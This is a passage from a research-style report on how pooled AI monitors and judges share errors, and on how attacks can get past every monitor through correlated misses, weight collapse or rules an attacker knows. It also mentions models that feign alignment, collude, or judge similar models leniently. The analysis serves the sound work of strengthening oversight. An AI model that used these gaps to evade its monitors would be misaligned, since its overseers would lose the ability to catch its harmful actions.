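One alternative is to count how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this for two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM, where each question has three wrong options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Pairs of the 71 models matched 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random wrong answers would match 12.7% of the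 time, and pairs of the 349 models matched 42.3% of the time on average.

This measure is useless for yes-or-no verdicts, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. It also ignores how often both models are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA:

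CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two, if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would.

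Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one answer. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 0.653. If they agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

For monitors, the most convenient measure is the *error correlation*, written ρ. Score each model 1 on a case it gets wrong and 0 on a case it gets right, then take the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to split the rate of shared mistakes into two parts. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

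share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the rate for independent errors, and the second comes from the correlation. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten, 1% of attacks would get past both if the misses were independent. With ρ = 0.39, a value that comes up below, 4.5% would get past both.

These measures compare two models at a time. The *co-failure rate*, written β, is the share of cases that every model in the pool gets wrong.

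### The effective number of votes

Error correlation also limits what a company gains by adding more models. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent models whose average error rate would be as precise as that of the correlated pool. If a single model's error on a case has variance v, the average over n independent models has variance v/n. For k models with an average correlation of ρ, the variance is v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Setting the two equal gives

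n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 3 models | 9 models | 100 models | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A pool of nine equally weighted models can therefore avoid weight collapse completely and still contain only about two models' worth of information.

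### Better models share more of their mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on HELM. Agreement also rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues consider this a safety risk because people will probably rely more on AI for oversight as models improve and their mistakes become harder to spot.

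The pattern also appears in much newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested *judges*, models that assess other models' answers, by having them pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 effective votes. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts to make ten judges, had an average error correlation of only 0.21 and were worth 3.5 effective votes.

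The correlation between a leading model and a small one was just 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading judges with five small ones, they got 3.8 effective votes, twice as many as from the six alone. The effective number of votes measures how little the votes repeat each other, so a group of poor but independent judges can have a high one. The mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok on one set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on a second set, about safety (71.3% against 68.0%).

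Shared mistakes also distort the marks that AI judges give other models. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without showing the judges the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. A monitor could be similarly lenient towards an agent built on a similar model.

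### Nine judges and about two votes

The strongest evidence for relying on one model comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges were models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, they classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

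The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Five judges already gave 1.96, and adding more similar judges cannot raise the total above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated how independent judges would have done by simulating votes from each judge's own error rates, separately for items on which people agreed a lot, somewhat or only a little. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real judges gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

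Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on choosing the likelier explanation of a story, and on picking the better of two AI answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Best single judge | Majority vote | Vote weighted by accuracy | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 94.0 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
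| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 91.2 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 95.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

The best judge clearly beat the vote on three tests and roughly tied with it on the fourth. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped. The best stable method, which estimates each judge's typical errors from the pattern of votes, closed 10.5% of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges on one test, but widened the gap on another. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

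Kohli also tried different prompts, which changed almost nothing. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models. Its best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best single judge. Every other panel drawn from the top five judges did worse than that single judge.

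These figures are a strong argument for moving nearly all the weight to the best judge when a company has a good record of how the judges performed on the same kind of case, but a much weaker one otherwise. Kohli identified the best judge using the same answers that decided the final score, and the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Anyone who had picked Claude for its SNLI results and then used it on MNLI would have been right 68.3% of the time, 3.7 percentage points below the panel.

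The result for accuracy weighting is also narrower than it sounds. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to accuracy would range only from about 0.106 to 0.118, making the vote almost the same as an unweighted one. Kohli didn't test Bayesian model averaging or Hedge, which could have put far more weight on the leader.

### When every model is wrong

Even when judges' errors are highly correlated, the other judges can be right where the best one is wrong. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on only 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. The best judge was wrong on 282, so on 231 of those at least one other judge was right.

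Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this comparison to limit what any combination can achieve. A majority vote always outputs one of the members' answers, and so does a *router*, which picks one model for each question. If every member is wrong, so is the output. The accuracy of such a rule is therefore at most 1 − β, and

largest possible gain = best model's error rate − β

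For Kohli's judges on MNLI, that is 0.282 − 0.051, or 23 percentage points, of which the majority vote got 0.2.

The limit applies to a pool of monitors with a single cut-off and weights that sum to one. If every monitor gives an attack a probability below 0.2, the linear pool and the log-odds pool are also below 0.2, whatever the weights. The limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading the members' answers.

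Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine β when there are three or more models. Suppose three monitors each miss 20 of 100 attacks, and any two of them have 8 misses in common. Their error correlation is 0.25 and they are worth two effective votes. But the 8 shared misses may be the same attacks for every pair, or different ones:

| Shared misses | Missed by all three | Missed by exactly two | Missed by a majority vote |
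|---|---|---|---|
| The same 8 attacks for every pair | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Different attacks for each pair | 0 | 24 | 24 |

When the shared misses differ, at least one monitor catches each attack, but the majority vote does worse than any monitor alone. When they are the same, the majority vote does much better than any single monitor, but no rule for combining the monitors can catch the last eight attacks. A company that looked only at error rates and correlations couldn't tell which situation it was in.

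Chen measured β for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming | Science (GPQA, multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best model's error rate | 16.4% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Every model wrong (β) | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Largest possible gain | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |

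There were 17 mathematics problems that none of the 67 models solved, so no vote or router could have corrected about a third of the best model's errors. On every science question, at least one model was right. The counts are small, and the true β for the science questions could be as high as 3%.

The difference seems to come from the format of the questions. Chen gave the models 79 of the science questions again without the answer options, and on ten of them (12.7%), no model was right. With four options, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right one by luck. If 52 models guessed independently, all of them would miss only about once in three million questions. Part of the 15-point gain on multiple-choice science is probably out of reach, because nobody can tell a lucky guess from knowledge. Yes-or-no verdicts are even easier to get right by luck, so the same caution applies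 to a low β among monitors.

Estimates of β from pairwise correlations were too low. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations between all 67 models predicted that every model would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual figure. The prediction was accurate for two models and got worse as the pool grew. Chen explains this with a simple model in which a fraction π of questions defeats everyone and the m models err independently on the rest, each with probability a:

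β = π + (1 − π) × aᵐ

Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions (π = 0.05), and each model independently fails on 20% of the rest (a = 0.2). Two models then both fail on 8.8% of questions, and five all fail on 5.03%. Adding more models barely lowers this rate, because almost all the remaining shared failures are on the 5% of questions that every model gets wrong.

The possible gain is also hard to obtain. Chen tried four routers on an easier mix of questions, where perfect choices among 15 models would have added 4.4 points to the best model's 92.3%. The most successful router captured about 9% of that gain, indistinguishable from none. Another router, a language model that read a description of each model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time. Chen didn't train routers for the mathematics and science questions, so we don't know how much of those larger gains a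 router could capture.

Majority voting often did worse than the best model in the group. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, it was less accurate by an average of 2 points on the easier questions and 10 points on the harder ones, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When models were similarly accurate, combining three different ones beat combining three separate answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on the harder questions. The advantage was smaller on a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike, and could have been due to chance.

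### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of all 15. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

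At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Gemini got 29 wrong, and on 24 of those some other model had the correct answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no unsupervised rule can extract them. "Know" may be too strong, because fourteen models guessing independently among four options would include at least one right answer 98% of the time. These models clearly weren't guessing independently, but some of the correct answers on those 24 questions may still have been luck.

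Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on a document the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree, so not all five misses show gaps in the models' knowledge. A company that finds a case where all its monitors were marked wrong should check the label before concluding that they share a blind spot.

However, bad labels don't seem to explain most shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities and tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, and removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

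### Similar models or hard questions?

Models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two monitors each miss 2% of easy attacks and 38% of hard ones, and half the attacks are hard. Even if their misses are independent within each half, 7.2% of all attacks get past both monitors, compared with 4% if each monitor missed 20% of attacks regardless of difficulty. The variation in difficulty alone gives their errors a correlation of 0.2.

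Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection to the work of Kim and Goel and their colleagues. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Most of the extra correlation shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

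But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. If all the models get certain questions wrong because they share a blind spot, it will treat those questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated. The correlation between them appeared only after the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data are inconclusive. For the larger Hugging Face set, they think some of the similarity is real, because the models group together by family and developer.

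Other attempts to adjust for difficulty found that it explains little. In Kohli's main test, difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. When Hossain and colleagues used the small models' results to adjust for difficulty, the correlation among leading models hardly changed. This second result is weak evidence, because the small models' errors are so weakly correlated with the leading models' errors that adjusting for them could have had little effect.

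A company can count the attacks that get past all its monitors without resolving this dispute, but the cause matters when it decides how to catch more of them. A different kind of monitor may catch these attacks if the current monitors miss them because of similar training, but it probably won't if the attacks are hard for any monitor.

### Do different model families help?

Combining models from different families did little to reduce shared mistakes when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. They used two kinds of simple probe to read each model's verdicts from its internal activations, then counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With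 the other kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The two-part formula explains why the benefit is so small. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, 4.5% of attacks get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.29 reduces that to 3.6%, while halving both miss rates at the original correlation reduces it to 2.1%. A company that accepts a less accurate monitor for the sake of variety can therefore end up with more shared misses.

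Using a different type of monitor may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' written verdicts. With one kind of probe, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but nearly all the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge and found that the two kinds also tended to make the same mistakes.

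Companies would like to detect shared mistakes without knowing the right answers, but they can't do this from agreement alone. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) shows algebraically that if two models' answers contain the same error, subtracting one answer from the other cancels it, so comparing the answers shows only the errors the models don't share.

Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models both accept both claims, they share a mistake, and we can tell this without knowing the right answer. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The check misses every case in which both models accept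 the false claim and reject the true one, so models that rarely contradict themselves will nearly always pass it, however many mistakes they share.

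## What protection is lost when one monitor decides, and how can the others keep a say?

Defence in depth works only if the protections fail in different conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far this is true of seven *alignment techniques*, ways of training or designing an AI system so that it doesn't cause harm.

Dung and Mai listed seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. AI might advance too far or too suddenly for the technique to keep up. A model might learn to feign good behaviour early in training. Several models might collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave generally. Checking an answer might be about as hard as producing it. A model might behave well in training but dangerously elsewhere. Finally, the technique might cost so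 much that developers skip it.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours what they rate highly | 5 | 0 |
| Learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI model gives the ratings, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
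| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity behind a trait such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains them on the results | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own | 1 | 2 |

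The first three techniques fit most easily into how companies already train models, and they share five failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous behaviour outside training, so Dung and Mai think the two could work well together if researchers can make them compatible. Scientist AI is the only technique without that failure mode, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for some time, which gives companies a reason not to use it.

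These counts are rough. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their discussion also raises deception and collusion as risks for iterated amplification, which would bring its total to four. The table also shows only that two techniques could fail in the same conditions, not how likely that is, but a company can measure how often its monitors fail together.

### Attacks that get past every monitor

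Suppose an alarm from any monitor sends the action to a human. In the earlier example of three monitors that each miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% of attacks get through if the misses are independent. If none of the monitors can detect 5% of attacks, and their other misses are independent, just over 5% get through. If one monitor decides alone, 10% get through in either case. Giving one monitor control therefore lets through 100 times as many attacks in the first case, but only about twice as many in the second.

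Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors miss the same harmful actions. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, 560 of them harmful enough that a monitor should block them. The monitors were four language models and a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Both models missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses had been independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and Opus both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent misses.

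Yang also calculated how many independent monitors would let through as many harmful actions as each pair did. When only outright blocks counted as catches, any two of the four language models were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent monitors, and the rules plus one language model were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Pairing the language models with a DeepSeek model from another company gave 1.3, no better than pairing models from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues had found little benefit from combining written verdicts with probes, but both of those depend on a language model, while Yang's rules don't.

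The rules also have serious weaknesses. They missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set of cases they weren't designed for, involving cloud services and similar systems. On data from another research team, where every monitor missed most of the cases, the combination of rules and a language model was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody tried to evade the monitors in these tests, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

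A monitor's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. For each possible group of three of the four language models, Yang looked at the 19 to 32 harmful actions that all three had failed to block. The fourth language model caught between 0 and 13 of these, depending on the group. The rules caught between 17 and 28, although on their own they missed about as many harmful actions as the average language model. An extra set of rules for cloud services lowered the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the groups of three had missed. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) and Hedge score each monitor separately, so they would have given the rules more weight for that improvement.

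### Alarms that vanish in the average

A company can lose the protection of its other monitors while still running all of them. After 200 cases of BMA in the running example, A has a weight of 0.9975, B has 0.0025 and C has 0.00005. Suppose A gives an attack a 0.01 probability of being harmful, while B and C are both certain that it is. The linear pool is

0.9975 × 0.01 + 0.0025 × 1 + 0.00005 × 1 = 0.0125

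The two certain alarms add only 0.0025 to the combined score, leaving it at one sixteenth of the company's cut-off of 0.2. With equal weights, the score would have been 0.67. Log-odds pooling doesn't help unless B or C gives a probability of exactly 1. If both give 0.999, the log-odds pool is 0.0103.

Lowering the cut-off isn't a practical remedy. For C to trigger a review when A and B give 0, the cut-off would have to be below 0.00005. If A typically gives harmless actions a probability of 0.01, the company would then have to review nearly every action.

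Averaging can prevent a monitor from triggering a review alone, even if no monitor's weight has fallen close to zero. In a linear pool, if one monitor gives a probability of harm of 1 and all the others give 0, the score equals that monitor's weight. If a review requires a score above 0.2, only a monitor with a weight above 0.2 can trigger one alone. The weights sum to 1, so at most four monitors can meet that condition, and any pool of five or more includes at least one that doesn't. In a pool of ten equally weighted monitors, none do, because each has a weight of 0.1.

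### Weight and correlation in one measure

The measure 1/Σw² depends only on the weights, and the effective number of votes depends only on how much the errors overlap, so each misses half of the problem. One formula covers both:

n = 1/(w′Rw)

Here w is the list of weights and R is a table of the error correlations between the models, with 1 wherever a model meets itself. To calculate w′Rw, take every pair of models, including each model paired with itself, multiply their two weights by their correlation, and add up the results. (Each pair of different models counts twice, once in each order.)

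The derivation is the same as for the effective number of votes, except that the models can have unequal weights. The formula reduces to 1/Σw² if the errors are independent, and to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) if k models have equal weights. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, then

w′Rw = ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σw²

The table applies this to nine models. In the last column, one model has a weight of 0.9 and the other eight share the remaining 0.1 equally, so Σw² is about 0.811.

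| Error correlation | Equal weights | One model holds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 3.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.391 | 2.18 | 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 1.55 | 1.08 |

Collapse onto one model therefore loses less information when the models already make similar errors. With nine models whose errors are independent, it loses nearly eight votes' worth. With a correlation of 0.391, the average among Kohli's nine judges, it loses about one, because shared mistakes had already removed the other seven.

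The formula 1/(w′Rw) also counts exact copies as one monitor. If B and C are copies of A and all three have equal weights, it gives 1, whereas 1/Σw² gives 3. Ecologists face the same issue when they measure species diversity. *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009) defines diversity using each species' share of the community and a table of similarities between species, and one version of that measure has the same form as 1/(w′Rw). *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) adds that treating all species as completely different is itself an ecological assumption. A company that reports only 1/Σw² likewise assumes that its monitors are completely different.

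A small drop in the number of independent votes the monitors are worth can mean many more missed attacks. Yang's results for Haiku and Opus imply an error correlation of about 0.43, so with equal weights the two are worth 1.4 independent votes. If Opus decided alone, that number would fall to 1, and the share of harmful actions missed would double from 5.2% to 10.5%.

### Any alarm

A company can let every monitor affect the decision by replacing the weighted average with an *any-alarm* rule, which sends an action to a human if any monitor's probability is above that monitor's own cut-off. The rule doesn't use the weights, so an alarm from C counts as much as one from A. An attack gets through only if every monitor misses it.

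The price is more false alarms. If three monitors each flag 5% of harmless actions independently, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

It would be 5% if the monitors always flagged the same harmless actions, and 15% if they never did.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 harmless actions and 10 attacks. One monitor with a 10% miss rate would raise 500 false alarms and catch nine attacks on average. The any-alarm rule would raise about 1,430 false alarms. It would catch nearly all ten attacks if the misses were independent, but only 9.5 on average if all three monitors missed the same 5% of attacks. With those shared misses, the company would review about 1,850 extra harmless actions for each extra attack caught.

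That comparison slightly favors the any-alarm rule, because the company could also lower A's cut-off until A alone flagged 14.3% of harmless actions, and A would then miss fewer attacks. The any-alarm rule is worth using only if it catches more attacks than A does for the same number of reviews. Whether it does depends on whether A rates the attacks it misses just below its cut-off or far below it, as with the disguised bug fixes that it typically rates at 0.05.

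The company can also raise every monitor's cut-off to limit total false alarms. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, mentions two standard corrections for running several detectors at once. If the false alarms are independent, each of three monitors can have a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or 1.70%, for a total of 5%. Dividing 5% by three gives a slightly stricter limit of 1.67%, which works however much the false alarms overlap. Either way, each monitor will miss more attacks because its cut-off is higher.

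*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested a system that accepted an AI-written database query only if every judge considered it correct, so any judge could reject it. The study tried all possible panels of one to six judges on 492 queries. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Panels of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but also rejected many more correct ones. Panels of the same size performed quite differently depending on their members, so a company can't choose a panel by size alone.

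One monitor can also dominate an any-alarm rule, by raising too many alarms. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, Claude Sonnet flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, while Opus flagged 18 and Haiku 13. Sonnet also missed the fewest harmful actions, so a company might not want to remove it. But an any-alarm rule produces at least as many false alarms as its noisiest monitor.

### Requiring more than one alarm

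A company can reduce false alarms by requiring at least k of its n monitors to agree, which is known as a *k-of-n* rule. The any-alarm rule is one of n, and a majority vote among three monitors is two of three. The table uses monitors that each miss 10% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless actions, with independent false alarms:

| Rule | Missed attacks if misses are independent | Missed attacks if 5% fool all three | False alarms |
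|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor decides | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Any alarm | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.01% |

Two of three does better here than a single monitor on both misses and false alarms. If 5% of attacks fool all three monitors, it also misses only slightly more attacks than the any-alarm rule and produces about a twentieth of the false alarms. (It would produce more than 0.7% if the monitors tended to flag the same harmless actions.)

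However, the table assumes that the three monitors are equally good and that their misses are unrelated, except on attacks that fool all three. If only C recognizes a certain kind of attack, both a two-of-three rule and the median miss every attack of that kind, so the any-alarm rule is safer.

Engineers have long known that voting among similar systems can improve reliability less than expected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people independently wrote programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The paper also describes a more recent test by Nogueira and colleagues of programs written by twelve AI models. A majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs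 had failed independently.

A k-of-n rule also gives two alarms the same weight whether the monitors looked at the same evidence or at different evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) argues that separate sources of evidence matter more than the number of votes, because monitors that read the same evidence tend to fail together.

### Escalation when monitors disagree

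Companies can also send an action to a human or to a slower, more expensive monitor when the first monitors disagree about it. If they all pass the action, it goes ahead, and if they all flag it, the company blocks it. As under the any-alarm rule, only attacks that every monitor misses get through unchecked. But a lone alarm doesn't have to stop the agent's work or take up a human's time if a better monitor can resolve the disagreement.

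Kohli's results suggest how much sending disagreements to humans could help. The nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 main test items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. If humans had correctly settled the other 681 items, only those 29 or so errors would have remained, compared with 282 for the best judge alone. Checking 681 items at random would have left about 90 of the best judge's errors. Disagreement was useful for choosing which items to check, but humans would have had to review about two thirds of them. That share should be lower for monitors that mostly see routine actions.

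The remaining errors are those on which all the judges agree, and it is easy to overestimate how much their agreement proves. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad answers in small samples using votes from ten judges. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they treated all the votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair of answers as one observation, regardless of how many judges had voted on it.

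Other systems escalate a case when a judge's confidence is low, rather than when judges disagree. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a method that chooses which judge to trust on each case and guarantees a level of agreement with human verdicts. It was often more precise than relying entirely on the strongest judge, and it cost less. But a monitor that is confidently wrong won't trigger escalation, even if another monitor would have disagreed.

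Running every monitor on every action can be expensive. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use a small set of labelled cases to decide which judges to call. They measure how much each judge would reduce the error of the panel chosen so far. They treat a judge that adds nothing as a copy and drop it, and if a judge helps only with certain cases, they call it only for those. In a test of safety judgements, this method averaged 2.29 calls per case instead of seven. Its squared error was 0.1094, compared with 0.1069 for the best method that called all seven judges and 0.1183 for the best single judge.

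This approach could keep a role for C, which is worse than A on average but much better at spotting disguised attacks. The company would need enough labelled examples of such attacks and some way to recognize suspicious cases before calling C. In two of Zhu and colleagues' other tests, the method called only one judge because the others added too little.

Any form of escalation also needs a person available to act on it. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 asked for human review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4% if those requests count as catches, fewer than any other monitor in the main test, but 9.8% if nobody is available to act on them. Yang found that five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on how the requests were counted.

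### The worst case among plausible models

A more theoretical proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), uses the weights to decide which models to take seriously, but doesn't average their answers. It gives the example of a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in a minority that predicts harm, the committee can vote to approve a dangerous action. It can avoid this by acting on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, since the true probability can't be higher than that.

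In practice, models aren't equally plausible, so the rule considers only those with enough weight. The company ranks its models from the highest BMA weight to the lowest. A model stays in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The company then blocks an action if any model in the set gives it too high a probability of harm.

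This comes with a guarantee if the true model is in the pool. Suppose that model started with weight w₀, and the company accepts a probability δ that the guarantee will fail. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight under BMA never falls below δ × w₀. So if the company chooses an α smaller than δ × w₀, the true model stays in the plausible set, and the highest probability of harm in the set is never lower than the true probability. The data don't have to be independent for this to hold.

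The rule doesn't protect B and C for long in the running example. Each monitor starts with a weight of one third, so a 5% chance of failure requires an α just below 0.0167. C drops out of the plausible set after about 80 cases and B after about 136, after which A decides alone. To keep C in the set after 200 cases, α would have to be below about 0.000045.

None of the monitors is exactly right, so there is no guarantee that dropping all but A does no harm, as there would be if A were the true model. The remaining monitor may be the worst at catching disguised attacks, as A was in the example with 990 routine actions.

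The choice of α therefore determines how much the other monitors influence the decision. At α = 1, only the top model counts. When α is close to zero, every monitor with more than a negligible weight stays in the set, so the method is in effect an any-alarm rule with the same cut-off for each of them.

Bengio and colleagues tested several values of α in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a rule that averages the theories' probabilities.

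The game had only ten actions and at most 1,024 possible theories, so the computer could calculate all the weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues list six problems that researchers would have to solve before using the method on real AI systems. These problems include preventing excessive caution, finding the most worrying plausible theory quickly enough, turning a written description of harm into something a model can assign a probability to, and correcting for errors in the estimated probabilities.

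Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the Scientist AI approach that Dung and Mai rated well. Their system withholds an answer if it predicts that giving the answer would increase the risk of harm by more than a set amount. They argue that the predictor is very unlikely to become dangerous because of goals of its own. But they measure safety by what the available data would lead a careful Bayesian to expect, and their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If none of the data suggests that a certain kind of action is harmful, the system can follow its rules and still allow that action.

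## Do several forecasters predict better than the best one?

A forecasting firm usually wants only the lowest average error, whereas a company that runs monitors wants to catch attacks. The Brier score of an averaged forecast is always at least as good as the average of the individual forecasters' scores. Whether the averaged forecast beats the best forecaster depends on how close the forecasters are in accuracy and how much they disagree.

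### Average error minus spread

The Brier score of an equal-weight linear pool follows an exact rule, which Aitchison and colleagues credit to Krogh and Vedelsby:

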